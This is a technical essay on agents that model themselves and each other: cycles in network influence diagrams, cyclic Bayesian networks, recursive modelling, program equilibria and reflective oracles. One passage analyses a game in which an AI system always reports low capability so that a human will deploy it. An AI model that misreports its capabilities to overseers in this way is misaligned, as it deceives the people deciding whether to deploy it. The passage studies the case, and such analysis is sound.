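The printed numbers for this example are inconsistent. Bob's probability that Alice uses the fast block is 0.8 in the story, 1 in the description of his Mod node, and 0 in the table of the node's values. Gal and Pfeffer also report that Alice never steals in either block. But with their payoffs, when Alice is leading, sending a fast runner is worth 42 or 72 to her, depending on Bob's call, and staying put is worth 10 or 0. She should steal in the fast block whatever she believes about Bob, so the example doesn't show how the two blocks depend on each other.

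The one-pitch game does show it, with one added payoff. If the runner is fast, Alice loses only 1 instead of 3 when she steals into a pitch-out, and all the other payoffs stay the same. The two blocks are named Slow and Fast. With a slow runner, Alice steals if she thinks the probability of a pitch-out, q, is less than 1/5. With a fast runner, her expected payoff is 1 − 2q from stealing and q from staying, so she steals if q is less than 1/3.

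Bob decides in Slow whether to pitch out. If he pitched out more than a third of the time, Alice wouldn't steal in either block, and he would do better to stop pitching out. If he pitched out less than a third of the time, the Alice in Fast would always steal. Bob would then expect a steal at least 80 percent of the time and would always want to pitch out. His rate must therefore be one third. At that rate, the Alice in Slow doesn't steal and the Alice in Fast is indifferent. Bob is willing to mix only if he expects a steal with probability 0.2, so the Alice in Fast must steal with probability 0.25 (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2).

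Bob's rate depends on Alice's and hers depends on his, yet the converted diagram has no cycle. These are the two paths that cross between the blocks:

```
Alice's choice in Fast → what Alice does in Fast
      → what Bob expects in Slow → Bob's payoff in Slow

Bob's choice in Slow → what Bob does in Slow
      → what Alice expects in Fast → Alice's payoff in Fast
```

Each path stops at a payoff. What Bob expects Alice to do affects what he stands to gain, and he picks his strategy with that in mind. But he doesn't observe her call, so no arrow leads from it to his choice.

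Solving the diagram therefore takes two stages. The first stage is to fill in any strategies, even bad ones, which makes the diagram a proper Bayesian network. For instance, if Bob pitches out half the time in Slow and Alice steals half the time in Fast, her expected payoff in Fast is 0.25. The second stage is to check whether anyone would want to change strategy. Alice would, because not stealing would bring her 0.5. An equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, a set of strategies that nobody wants to change. A self-loop fails at the first stage because the weights add up to more than 1 whatever strategies Bob adopts in K and L, so he has no expected payoff to improve on.

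Agents can also model each other without a cycle if the chain of models stops, as it did in Gal and Pfeffer's rock-paper-scissors player. The bottom model was an automaton in which Alice plays whatever move a simple predictor outputs. If the predictor outputs rock, a Bob who expects Alice to follow it plays paper. An Alice who expects paper plays scissors, a Bob who expects scissors plays rock, and an Alice who expects rock plays paper. The automaton and the two higher models of Alice cover all three of her moves, so Gal and Pfeffer stopped there. One can solve such a chain from the bottom up, one best response at a time. A cycle has no bottom, so the strategies have to be found together.

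### Arrows between strategies

An ordinary MAID has arrows for how one event affects another, but none for this second kind of dependence, where one agent's strategy affects what another agent's strategy should be. Hammond and colleagues add these arrows in what they call a mechanised MAID.

They give every variable in the diagram an extra parent, which represents the mechanism that sets the variable's value. For a chance or utility node, this parent is the node's probability table. For a decision, it is the decision rule, their name for the strategy at that decision. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) calls a diagram with only these extra parents an "independent mechanised graph". The full version also has arrows between mechanisms. These arrows always point to decision rules, because agents choose their rules in light of everything else, while the tables for chance events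 are given.

In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) gives a reason to draw such arrows. If something disrupts production at one firm in a supply chain, the effect on the whole chain depends on how the other firms change their strategies, which depends on whether they know about the disruption.

As Fox and colleagues explain, an arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule only if the choice of rule strategically relies on that mechanism. For two decisions, one can check this on the graph. Suppose the question is whether Bob's rule depends on Alice's. Take Alice's rule as an unknown variable, and ask whether learning it could tell Bob anything more about his later payoffs once he knows his own call and whatever he observes before making it. In the pitch-out game it could, because he doesn't see her call. The same holds the other way round, so the mechanised diagram has a cycle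 in its top row:

```
   Alice's rule   ⇄   Bob's rule
        ↓                 ↓
      Steal           PitchOut
          ↘           ↙
           the payoffs
```

If Bob could see the runner go before he made his call, he would learn nothing more from Alice's rule, so the arrow from her rule to his would disappear and there would be no loop to solve. He would pitch out exactly when she steals. Knowing that, Alice would stay put, since she would get −3 for stealing and 0 for staying.

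Bob's self-loop looks quite different. Here the cycle is in the bottom row, among the actions:

```
   Bob's rule in K          Bob's rule in L
          ↓                        ↓
   Bob's call in K    ⇄     Bob's call in L
```

In Hammond and colleagues' mechanised MAIDs, the lower level is acyclic, as in any MAID, and cycles are allowed only between mechanisms. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) gives a very simple game whose MAID is acyclic but whose relevance graph, which shows only how the decision rules depend on one another, has a cycle.

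It also doesn't matter who moves first. In a hiring game that Hammond and colleagues use, a worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then decides whether to offer a job, and it sees only the worker's education. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while a degree subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away.

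The arrows between events all run forward in time, from temperament to education to the job offer. But the worker's best rule depends on the firm's. If the firm hires only graduates, both kinds of worker should study, and if it hires everybody, neither should. The firm's best rule also depends on the worker's, because the worker's rule determines what the firm can learn from a degree. If only hard workers study, the firm should hire only graduates. If everybody studies, the firm learns nothing from a degree and should hire graduates only if more than a third of all workers are hard-working.

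A cycle among rules can have several solutions, just as a self-loop does. Suppose half of the workers are hard-working. In one equilibrium of the hiring game, everybody studies and the firm hires only graduates. In another, nobody studies and the firm hires everybody. The probabilities remain valid because each equilibrium is a separate set of rules and gives a distribution that adds up to 1. Hammond and colleagues ask their questions of all the equilibria, for instance whether fixing some variable would raise an agent's expected payoff in every equilibrium. In Bob's self-loop, by contrast, "both calls are pitch-outs" and "both calls are ordinary pitches" are solutions under the same set of rules, so a single sum counts them both.

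## Where the rule excludes too much and where it secures too little

The ban on self-loops, which Theorem 3.1 appears to justify, excludes some NIDs that have a clear answer if one reads the Mod nodes slightly differently, and it allows some NIDs that go wrong. Gal and Pfeffer do not discuss the problem cases below, so the analysis is not theirs, but it starts from their definitions and uses numbers small enough to check by hand.

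### Loops that come to an end

In the converted diagram, a Mod node takes one value and keeps it. If Bob defers from K to L with probability p and from L to K with probability q, the two nodes point at each other permanently with probability pq.

Suppose instead that Bob draws his procedure afresh each time he consults a model of himself. He starts in K, where he follows his own judgement with probability 1 − p. Otherwise he asks what he would do in L, and there he follows his judgement with probability 1 − q. If he doesn't, he returns to K and draws again. The chance that he is still undecided after n rounds is (pq)ⁿ, which goes to zero whenever pq is below 1. His judgement in K settles the call with probability

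(1 − p) × (1 + pq + (pq)² + …) = (1 − p) / (1 − pq)

and his judgement in L settles it with probability p(1 − q) / (1 − pq). The two add up to 1, so

φ_K = [(1 − p) × θ_K + p(1 − q) × θ_L] / (1 − pq)

For p = q = 0.5, the weights are two thirds and one third. If Bob favours an ordinary pitch in K and a pitch-out in L, he pitches out one time in three when he starts from K and two times in three when he starts from L. For p = q = 0.01, he pitches out from K with probability only 0.0099, but the ban treats this case the same as the first.

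This is the old mixture formula, written once for each block:

φ_K = (1 − p) × θ_K + p × φ_L

φ_L = (1 − q) × θ_L + q × φ_K

One can substitute one line into another until nothing is left to replace, unless the lines form a loop, in which case one has to solve them together. Fresh draws don't change how anyone plays in a NID that obeys the ban, because a chain of self-models there never returns to a block and so never draws twice in the same place. Bob's planning doesn't change either, because his plan in K sometimes takes effect as long as p is below 1, so he should still choose the call that is best against the Alice he expects there.

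### The condition for any number of blocks

Number the blocks that contain Bob's decision from 1 to m. Let W be the matrix whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the probability that Bob defers from block i to a different block j, and let S be the diagonal matrix whose entry sᵢ is the probability that he follows his own judgement in block i. Each sᵢ and the entries in row i of W add up to 1. An automaton has sᵢ = 1, with its fixed rule in place of a judgement. If θ and φ are tables with one row per block and one column per call, then

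φ = Sθ + Wφ, and so φ = (I − W)⁻¹Sθ

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + W + W² + …, which counts how often Bob can expect to visit each block.

The inverse exists exactly when every block either sometimes uses itself or can reach, through a chain of deferrals that each have positive probability, a block that sometimes does.

This is enough because the shortest route to such a block takes at most m − 1 deferrals. So wherever Bob starts, the probability that he settles the call within m draws is at least some c > 0. The chance that he is still undecided after km draws is therefore at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which goes to zero as k grows.

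The condition is also necessary. If a block can't reach one that uses itself, then it and all the blocks it can reach only defer to one another. Their equations set each one's play equal to an average of the others' play. Any distribution over calls satisfies these equations if all these blocks share it, so the equations don't determine what Bob does.

If the deferral probabilities depend on something Bob observes, such as the noise of the crowd, the condition has to hold for each thing he might observe.

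Fresh draws can give strange results near the edge of this condition. Suppose Bob always defers from K to L, and in L he defers to K with probability 0.99 and to a pitch-out automaton with probability 0.01. He is then certain to pitch out, because the chain can stop only at the automaton, but he needs a hundred rounds on average to get there.

Whether fresh draws are the right reading depends on what Bob is unsure about. If his lapses are spontaneous, he may well follow his gut on one consultation and not on the next, much as a program can decide at random when to stop simulating another program. But he may be unsure about something settled, such as whether he is the sort of manager who goes with his gut. Asking himself again won't change that, so K and L could still defer to each other forever without reaching an answer.

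### Cycles in other probabilistic models

Researchers who study cyclic Bayesian networks face the same choice. *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network with a cycle may have zero, one or infinitely many joint distributions that agree with its conditional probability tables.

Bob's loop can have one compatible distribution or infinitely many, depending on whether the diagram includes the Mod nodes. Suppose p = q = 0.5, and his judgement is an ordinary pitch in K and a pitch-out in L. If the Mod nodes are separate variables, they point at each other a quarter of the time. Any mixture of matching calls is then allowed, so Bob's pitch-out rate in K can be anything from 0.25 to 0.5. If the modeller leaves the Mod nodes out and gives each call a table of probabilities that depends on the other call, only one distribution is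 compatible. Both calls are ordinary pitches, both are pitch-outs, or the call is an ordinary pitch in K and a pitch-out in L, with probability one third each. The pitch-out rates are then one third in K and two thirds in L, as with fresh draws.

Baier and colleagues also offer a way to compute an answer when the tables alone don't determine one. They cut each cycle at a variable, guess that variable's distribution, compute its distribution one step later, and repeat. For Bob's call in K, each step turns a guess of g for the pitch-out rate into 0.25 + 0.25g. A starting guess of 0 gives 0.25, then 0.3125, then 0.328, approaching one third. A starting guess of 1 also converges to one third. Their method redraws the variables without parents at every step, including Bob's Mod nodes, so it amounts to fresh draws. The drawback is that the variable at the cut need only match its table in overall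 frequency, not case by case.

The limit provably exists and is unique if no table contains a probability of 0 or 1. This test doesn't apply to Bob, because selectors copy with certainty and so have tables of 0s and 1s. For Bob, one has to check whether the blocks can reach a block that uses itself.

A modeller can obey the ban and still get close to the same answer by unrolling the loop, which Baier and colleagues say practitioners often do with cyclic networks. The modeller makes several copies of K and L, has each copy defer only to the next, and lets Bob follow his own judgement in the last. If his judgements stay the same in every copy, the error after three rounds is at most (0.25)³, or about 1.6 percent.

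In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its causes and some random noise. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) calls a model uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for almost every value of the noise. This guarantees a single distribution for the observed variables. Bob's loop isn't uniquely solvable when p and q are both positive, because mutual deferral leaves several solutions.

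But unique solvability allows some loops that Gal and Pfeffer forbid, even if each Mod node takes only one value. Suppose that in K, Bob defers to L only when the crowd is loud, and in L, he defers to K only when the crowd is quiet. The arrows form a self-loop, but if both blocks refer to the same crowd, the two deferrals never happen together. Bob follows his judgement in L when the crowd is loud and his judgement in K when the crowd is quiet.

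A third approach keeps the undetermined cases and divides the weights by their total. Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, derive this rule for variables with finitely many values. They cut the loop, guess a value at the cut, and keep only the runs in which the guess is right. They prove that the result doesn't depend on where they cut. If two variables always copy each other, the rule gives equal probability to every value they can share. It gives no answer if the equations never have a solution.

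The rule gives Bob a pitch-out rate of 0.4 in K, not one third. With two possible calls, a guess always passes when K and L defer to each other but passes only half the time otherwise, so the rule keeps too many of the runs in which they defer to each other. The rule could make sense where inconsistent histories can't occur, and Ferradini and colleagues mention causal loops in general relativity as one motivation for studying cycles. But nothing comparable rules out occasions on which Bob makes up his mind, so fresh draws seem a better model of him.

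### Three readings of the ban

Gal and Pfeffer state their rule once in terms of labels and once in terms of an agent modelling itself, and the two versions don't quite match. One can read the rule in three ways:

| What every arrow in a forbidden cycle shares | Example that only this reading forbids |
|---|---|
| The same label, whoever owns the decision | In K, Alice thinks Bob calls the pitch by L, and in L she thinks he calls it by K |
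| The same agent and the same decision, which the agent owns | None |
| The same agent, with any of the decisions it owns | In K, Bob thinks he makes his first call by L, and in L he thinks he makes his second call by K |

The first reading forbids something harmless, because Alice's expectations about a pitch don't influence Bob's call on it.

The example in the last row is also harmless if the first pitch comes first in both blocks. Bob's first call in L feeds into his first call in K. That call can affect his second call in K, which feeds into his second call in L. No arrow leads from a second call back to a first one.

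The middle reading, which is the definition of a self-loop used so far, is enough for the proof of Theorem 3.1 if the blocks share one order of moves. Each decision can then have the same number in every block, so no arrow between blocks leads to a lower number. Any cycle therefore contains only level arrows, which join one agent's own action nodes for a single decision, so it is a self-loop in the middle sense.

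A modeller can check for a shared order by listing which decisions lead to which others in each block and pooling the lists. A shared order exists if the pooled list contains no cycle. Gal and Pfeffer's examples all have a shared order, because the agents either move at the same time or move in the same order in every block.

### Blocks that disagree about who moves first

The rule fails when the blocks don't share an order. Suppose Bob believes he can wait for the runner to move before calling the pitch, while Alice believes she can read the catcher's stance before sending the runner. In K, Bob sees Alice's move before he acts, and he thinks she decides by L. In L, Alice sees Bob's move before she acts, and she thinks he decides by K. Each is certain that they use their own judgement.

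The NID has an arrow from K to L labelled {Bob, Steal} and an arrow from L to K labelled {Alice, PitchOut}. Nobody models themselves, and the labels differ, so the NID contains no self-loop on any of the three readings. Yet the conversion produces a cycle of six nodes:

```
Node in the converted diagram                    Number
Steal_Bob^K        (what Bob sees Alice do)       1⅔
→ BR[PitchOut]^K   (Bob's considered choice)      2
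→ PitchOut_Bob^K   (what Bob does)                2⅓
→ PitchOut_Alice^L (what Alice sees Bob do)       1⅔
→ BR[Steal]^L      (Alice's considered choice)    2
→ Steal_Alice^L    (what Alice does)              2⅓
→ Steal_Bob^K      (back to the start)            1⅔
```

Step 3 of the conversion adds the arrows from what each manager sees to what that manager chooses. Step 4 adds the arrows from the choice to the action, and step 5 adds the two arrows between blocks.

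Gal and Pfeffer's proof, which supplies the numbering, fails here because it assumes that arrows between blocks never lead to a lower number. In K, Steal comes first and PitchOut second, so their numbers are 1 and 2. In L the order is reversed. Both arrows between blocks therefore lead from 2⅓ down to 1⅔.

The payoffs of the one-pitch game make the cycle worse than a self-loop because, unlike a self-loop, a loop that passes through someone's considered choice can have too few solutions. Bob's best reply is to pitch out exactly when he sees a steal, and Alice's is to steal exactly when she sees no pitch-out. No pair of moves fits both replies, so the weights add up to 0. If Bob gives L only probability p in K, and Alice gives K only probability q in L, the total is 1 − pq, which follows from the formula 1 + (a − b)(c − d) with a − b = −p and c − d = q.

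Baier and colleagues use the same pair of contradictory dependencies to show how their unfolding can fail to settle. If Alice steals, Bob pitches out, so she stays. Because she stays, he throws an ordinary pitch, so she steals again. Their long-run average gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter. This answer is well defined, but it poorly describes two managers who each believe they react perfectly to what they see.

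A modeller can avoid the problem by requiring a shared order in addition to the ban, or by converting the NID and checking the result for cycles. The second option allows more NIDs, because blocks with different orders cause a problem only if the arrows between them form a cycle.

### Profits added across blocks

Even an acyclic diagram can give the wrong answer, because Gal and Pfeffer's definition adds up an agent's utilities from every block. In the toothpaste example, the company adds its profit in the main block to its profit in the Bias block.

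With the corrected payoffs, the totals depend on whether the company advertises in the main block and what it decides about production in Bias. If it doesn't advertise, it decides about production in the main block, where it is unbiased, and it holds.

| Main block | Bias | Profit in main block | Profit in Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise | Increase | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Advertise | Hold | 23 | 41 | 64 |
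| Don't advertise | Increase | 15 | 48 | 63 |
| Don't advertise | Hold | 15 | 41 | 56 |

The intended solution is in the third row, where the company doesn't advertise, Bias increases production, and the total is 63. Switching only Bias to "hold" would lower the total to 56, and changing only the advertising decision would lower it to 52, so neither decision is worth changing on its own.

But the same is true of the second row. The company advertises, and Bias holds production because an increase would lower the total from 64 to 52. Given that Bias holds, not advertising would lower the total to 56. This is a second equilibrium, and it makes no sense as a description of bias. Given its inflated estimate of sales, the company in Bias should increase production. It holds only because the sum makes it care about profits in a block whose probabilities it rejects. (There is also a mixed equilibrium,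 in which the company advertises with probability 7/19 and Bias holds with probability 11/19.)

These results follow Gal and Pfeffer's formal definition, which checks one decision at a time and keeps all others fixed, including the agent's own other decisions. The problem gets worse if an agent's decisions must together be a best response, because the company could then change both decisions at once and move from 63 to 64, and only the senseless equilibrium would remain.

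The remedy is to keep the narrower convention used so far and judge each decision only by the agent's own utilities in the block where it decides. The company in Bias then increases production, so it doesn't advertise in the main block, and this is the only equilibrium.

Gal and Pfeffer come close to this remedy in their proof about Bayesian games, where they optimise an agent's utility in each block separately. This works there because an agent's decision as one type does not affect its utility in the block for another type. Self-modelling removes this separation, since a decision in Bias now affects profit in the main block. The sum can also cause problems without self-modelling. The conversion copies Alice's payoff as Bob expects it, and if that copy counts as hers, she will partly be maximising the payoff Bob expects her to get.

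### Plans that will never take effect

Once the toothpaste company has advertised, its own plan for production never takes effect, so the definitions don't support Gal and Pfeffer's claim that it should hold.

A similar difficulty arises in their proof about Bayesian games, where the block for one player's type also contains decisions for the other players that never affect that player's payoff. They keep these decisions from being arbitrary by picking one action for each and adding a utility of 1 for choosing it. This is fine for decisions that don't represent anything, but for the toothpaste company it would only hide the problem, because a modeller could just as easily reward a plan to increase production.

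A less arbitrary remedy uses Selten's idea of the trembling hand. The company follows its own plan with a small probability ε, which then shrinks to zero. If it advertises and plans to hold, it expects 23ε + 4(1 − ε) = 4 + 19ε. If it plans to increase production, it expects 4. Holding is better for any positive ε, which is the answer Gal and Pfeffer wanted.

This isn't enough, because not advertising is worth 15, which is more than 4 + 19ε unless ε is above 11/19, or about 0.58. For small ε the company never advertises, so its production plan still affects nothing. The modeller must also include a small probability δ that the company advertises by mistake. A plan to hold then adds 19δε to the expected profit, so that plan is the only best response however small the two probabilities are.

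The same remedy works for the unaware Bob, whose best response is arbitrary in R, the block for what really happens. If he gets a small chance of using his own judgement there, Alice still sees a pitch-out rate close to 0.44 and stays put. His best plan in R is then never to pitch out, which is the best he could do given the facts.

Small probabilities can't replace the rule that each block's decisions are evaluated only by that block's utilities. In the second toothpaste equilibrium, the company would lose 8 in total by not advertising, or 12 by increasing production in Bias. Small enough changes to the probabilities can't outweigh those losses, so the equilibrium remains.

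The remedy also becomes ambiguous when an agent will follow none of its plans. Suppose a marketing department decides whether to advertise, and the bias is still certain to determine the production decision after any advertisement. If each plan has an independent chance ε of taking effect, the executives should plan not to advertise, because a biased production decision would almost certainly follow an advertisement. If a single rare event gives them back control of both decisions, they should plan to advertise and hold, which brings 23 instead of 15. Both answers stay the same as ε goes to zero, so the modeller has to decide whether control over one decision would bring control over the other.

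## Theories that let an agent's self-model refer back to itself

Gal and Pfeffer forbid an agent's models of itself from forming a loop. Other theories let an agent reason about its own reasoning, or about others who reason about it, and still reach an answer. Some stop the chain of models at a fixed or random depth. Others allow the loop and look for expectations that come true when the agent acts on them.

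### Stopping at a fixed depth

A chain of models ends when it reaches a model that contains no other models. In *A Rigorous, Operational Formalization of Recursive Modeling* (Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee, 1995), an agent has a payoff table for its own decision and one or more models of each other agent, with a probability for each model. A model may describe a rational agent with its own table and models. It may also describe something that isn't rational, such as a piece of furniture, or give every action the same probability. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee argue that the nesting must end because an agent has limited knowledge of what others think and eventually has to use equal probabilities.

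In their example, two robots survey a dangerous site. An observation from point P1 is worth 2 and one from P2 is worth 4. Both robots benefit from every observation, but each robot's travel reduces only its own payoff. Trees may hide P2 from the second robot, and the first robot thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the second can see P2. The first robot doesn't know how the second models it, so it assumes the second considers all of the first robot's actions equally likely. On that assumption, the second robot goes to P2 if it can see it and otherwise stays put. The first robot's expected payoff is then 1.4 from going to P1, 2 from going to P2 and 0.4 from staying, so it goes to P2. It would go to P1 instead if it thought the second robot had more than a 0.25 chance of seeing P2.

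Foxabbott and colleagues use the same bottom-up method to solve games in which the agents disagree about the game itself. At depth 0, every agent but one follows a fixed policy, so the remaining agent has an ordinary decision problem. At depth k, agents have beliefs about models of depth k − 1 or lower. The method finds the best responses at the bottom and replaces those agents' beliefs with the resulting policies, which reduces the depth by one. After k rounds, every agent in the real game has a policy. Foxabbott and colleagues call this result a recursive best response solution.

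They apply this to their AI system that wrongly thinks the human wants to deploy it only if it is weak. The system gets 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise, while the human gains 1 by deploying an honest system and loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one. With three levels, the solution is as follows.

1. The system believes that the human expects truthful reports. A human with that expectation, and with the preferences the system attributes to them, would deploy the system exactly when it reports low capability.
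2. The system's best response is always to report low capability.
3. The real human foresees this, sees the true capability, and deploys the system exactly when the report is true.

Capability is low 90 percent of the time, so the system averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, although it expects 1. It would have received 1 if it had always been honest.

Foxabbott and colleagues prefer this to Nash equilibrium because an equilibrium can allow the human in the system's mistaken model to behave arbitrarily. The real human knows that the model is wrong, so what they plan to do in it doesn't affect their payoff. But the system believes the model is true and has no reason to expect a human in it to act at random.

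An answer exists if there are finitely many decisions and every situation an agent could meet occurs in some model it considers possible. But the answer can depend on where the chain stops. If the bottom model in the pitch-out game has Alice steal half the time, Bob's best response is to pitch out. Each extra level then moves one step further round the game's cycle of best responses, without ever reaching the equilibrium rate of 0.2. Zeng and Doshi, who also stop at a level-0 model, defend best responses by arguing that a game may have several equilibria and that other agents may not play any of them.

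Neither method gives an agent doubts about itself. In the hierarchies of Foxabbott and colleagues, an agent's model contains beliefs for every other agent but not for the agent itself, which already knows its own beliefs under the coherence condition. To include his suspicion that he will give in to the experts, Bob would have to treat his later self as another player.

The economist Barton Lipman studied a regress that does concern the agent itself, the endless series of decisions about how much to think that Bob faced when thinking used up resources. In a 1991 paper on "how to decide how to decide", Lipman kept the whole infinite sequence and showed that, under suitable conditions, one larger problem can represent it. Its options already include the ways of choosing how to choose, so there is no further level to add. An optimal choice is then well defined, given how the agent perceives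 its problem. But an agent with little time may not be able to find that choice, and the larger problem is much richer than the one the agent started with.

### Stopping at random

Programs that read each other's code before playing a game face a similar regress. Suppose each of two programs can pay 1 to give the other 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both do better if both pay than if neither does, but each does better by keeping its own money, whatever the other does. A program could simulate the other and copy its choice, but if both do this, neither ever finishes.

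One way around this is to inspect the code without running it. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament where many programs looked for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you" and cooperated if they found it. He doubts that the trick makes sense when considered carefully, but says that such quick checks can be better than nothing.

His guest, Caspar Oesterheld, had earlier proposed a program that simulates its counterpart most of the time but cooperates without simulating anything with a small probability ε. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program with ε = 0.1. At each level it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and cooperates at once if the number is below 0.1. One run might go like this:

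1. Alice's program draws 0.62, so it simulates Bob's.
2. The simulated copy of Bob's program draws 0.35, so it simulates Alice's.
3. That copy of Alice's program draws 0.04, so it cooperates without simulating anything.
4. The copy of Bob's program sees this and cooperates, so Alice's program does too.

Bob's own program has a separate run, which probably differs in length but gives the same result. The chance that a run needs more than n draws is 0.9ⁿ, so it stops with probability 1, after ten draws on average. The same reasoning gave Bob's self-loop an answer when he drew his procedure afresh at each step.

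The programs are also hard to exploit. A program that always defects against them gets 3 one time in ten, for an average of 0.3, while one that cooperates gets 2. Oesterheld's program does lose 1 for nothing in a tenth of its games against a defector.

Its guarantee doesn't automatically extend to larger groups. Suppose each of three programs stops at once with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others with independent random draws. A run that doesn't stop at once finishes only if both simulations finish, so the chance s that a run ever finishes satisfies s = 0.1 + 0.9s². The correct solution is the smaller one, 1/9, so eight runs in nine would go on forever. The programs are sure to finish only if ε is at least 0.5.

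The action the two programs take when they stop early also determines their actions at every level above, so if that action were defection, they would always defect. Each program refers back to itself through its counterpart, but it has no uncertainty about its own decision procedure. It has both programs' code, and only the random draws are unpredictable.

### Expectations that change what an act is worth

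In some situations an agent's expectations about its own act affect how much it would enjoy the act. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin built a theory of this in 2006. They assume that people compare what they get with what they expected to get, and that losses hurt more than equal gains please. A plan x is a personal equilibrium if

U(x | x) ≥ U(x′ | x) for every available x′

where U(x′ | x) is the value of doing x′ after expecting to do x. In other words, a person who expects to follow the plan will want to follow it.

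Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at 100, the shoes cost 120, and she feels gains at their full value and losses at twice their value. If she expected to buy the shoes but doesn't, she feels a loss of 200 for the shoes and a gain of 120 for the money she keeps, totaling −80. If she buys them without having expected to, she loses 20 on the purchase itself, and also feels a gain of 100 for the shoes and a loss of 240 for the money she spends, totaling −160.

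| | She expected to buy | She expected not to buy |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | −20 | −160 |
| She doesn't buy | −80 | 0 |

She does better by following whichever plan she expected to follow, so buying the shoes and not buying them are both personal equilibria. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that people choose the best plan they can rely on themselves to carry out, which here is not to buy the shoes.

The shopper's probability for her own act has a use in her decision here, whereas Spohn argued that an agent's probability for its own act has none. However, the probability that matters is the one she had before she reached the shop, which is fixed by the time she chooses.

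John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti had introduced a more general theory of psychological games in 1989, in which payoffs can depend on what the players believe, including about one another's beliefs. In equilibrium, everyone plays a best response and all the beliefs are correct. Suppose Bob wants to surprise his wife with flowers or chocolates, and his payoff is the probability she gave to the present he didn't bring. If she is sure of either present, he will bring the other. In the only equilibrium, he chooses each half the time and she expects that.

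Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti proved that a finite game of this kind has an equilibrium if payoffs change continuously with beliefs. Even a small jump in payoffs can leave a game without an equilibrium. Suppose Bob's payoff from bringing chocolates is always 0.5, while his payoff from bringing flowers is 1 if his wife thought the probability of flowers was below one half, and 0 otherwise. He then always brings flowers if her probability is below one half and never does if it is one half or more. Her belief is wrong in both cases, so there is no equilibrium.

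The shopper may be unsure which plan she will follow, but she always chooses whatever is best for her when she gets to the shop. To give her Bob's kind of doubt, a modeller would have to add a chance that something else makes the choice.

### Distrust that sustains itself

An agent's beliefs about its later selves can confirm themselves over many periods, as the shopper's expectations do in a single decision. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, a forum post, gives the example of Dean, who wants to be hard-working. He stays up late to work because he doesn't believe he would work hard tomorrow even if he went to bed early.

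The post treats an agent as a series of selves, one for each step. Each self sees what the earlier ones did before choosing an action, and wants to maximize the total discounted reward from its own step onwards. The agent is "locally rational" if each self does what is best given its beliefs about its successors. Suppose every self can choose a reward of 0, 1 or 2, and the discount factor is 0.9. The selves all choose 1, and each believes that if any self chooses anything else, all later selves will choose 0. Choosing 2 would bring only 2, while choosing 1 brings 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Each self correctly predicts what its successors will actually do, but the agent gets 10 when it could have had 20.

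This depends on a threat that isn't credible, since a self that saw a deviation would do better by taking 2 than by punishing everyone, itself included. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring that every plan be a best response after every possible history. In this example, that requirement removes the distrust. Let m be the lowest total that any self can expect after any history. A self can always take 2 and leave its successor with at least m, so its best choice brings at least 2 + 0.9m. This is true after every history, so m is at least 2 + 0.9m. It follows that m is at least 20, which is the agent's maximum, so the agent can't get stuck with less.

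The post's definition doesn't require the selves' preferences to conflict, but the distrust can survive this stricter test only if they do. Present bias creates that conflict. The gym-goer with β = 0.7 values today's visit at 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, so they won't go for the sake of that visit alone. But today they value each future visit at 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, before ordinary discounting.

Suppose the person expects to keep going as long as they have never missed a visit, and never to go again once they have. With a discount factor of 0.9 between visits, going today is worth −0.4 + 1.4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 12.2 and skipping is worth 0, so they go. After a missed visit, they expect never to go again whatever they do today, so going is worth −0.4 and skipping is worth 0, and they stay at home. Someone who starts with that expectation never goes. In both patterns, the person's choice is a best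 response after every history, and they correctly predict what they will do.

The post attributes a similar idea to the psychologist George Ainslie, who describes willpower as a bargain that people enforce by predicting their own behavior. Someone who has resisted temptation before can expect to resist again, and that expectation gives them a reason to resist now. According to the post, people probably rarely make such calculations and rely instead on an identity, such as being a recovering alcoholic, which they expect their later selves to respect too.

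### Predictions that may be random

An agent that can see a prediction of its own action can also act against it. Suppose a program for choosing pitches consults a perfect predictor of its own behaviour and always does the opposite of what it predicts. Any definite prediction would then be wrong.

In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed that the problem disappears if the predictor may answer at random in exactly the right cases. They called such a predictor a reflective oracle. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, define it through questions of the form "Is the probability that program T produces output α on input x above p?" For each program and input, the oracle relies on a set of probabilities q, one for each possible output, which add up to 1. It follows these rules:

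- if p is below the output's q, the answer is yes;
- if p is above it, the answer is no;
- if p equals it, the answer may be yes or no with any probability.

Each q must also be at least the probability that the program produces that output. If the program is certain to finish, the q's therefore equal its true output probabilities.

Suppose the contrary program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of pitching out is above one half. It throws an ordinary pitch if the answer is yes and pitches out if the answer is no. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, so the program would never pitch out. If it were below one half, the oracle would always answer no, so the program would always pitch out. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, in which case the oracle is free to randomise. Answering yes half the time makes the program pitch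 out half the time, so the probability is consistent even though the program does the opposite of what each answer indicates.

The same reasoning applies to thresholds other than one half. If the query were whether the program's probability of pitching out is above 0.8, the program would pitch out with probability 0.8, and the answer to the query would be yes one time in five.

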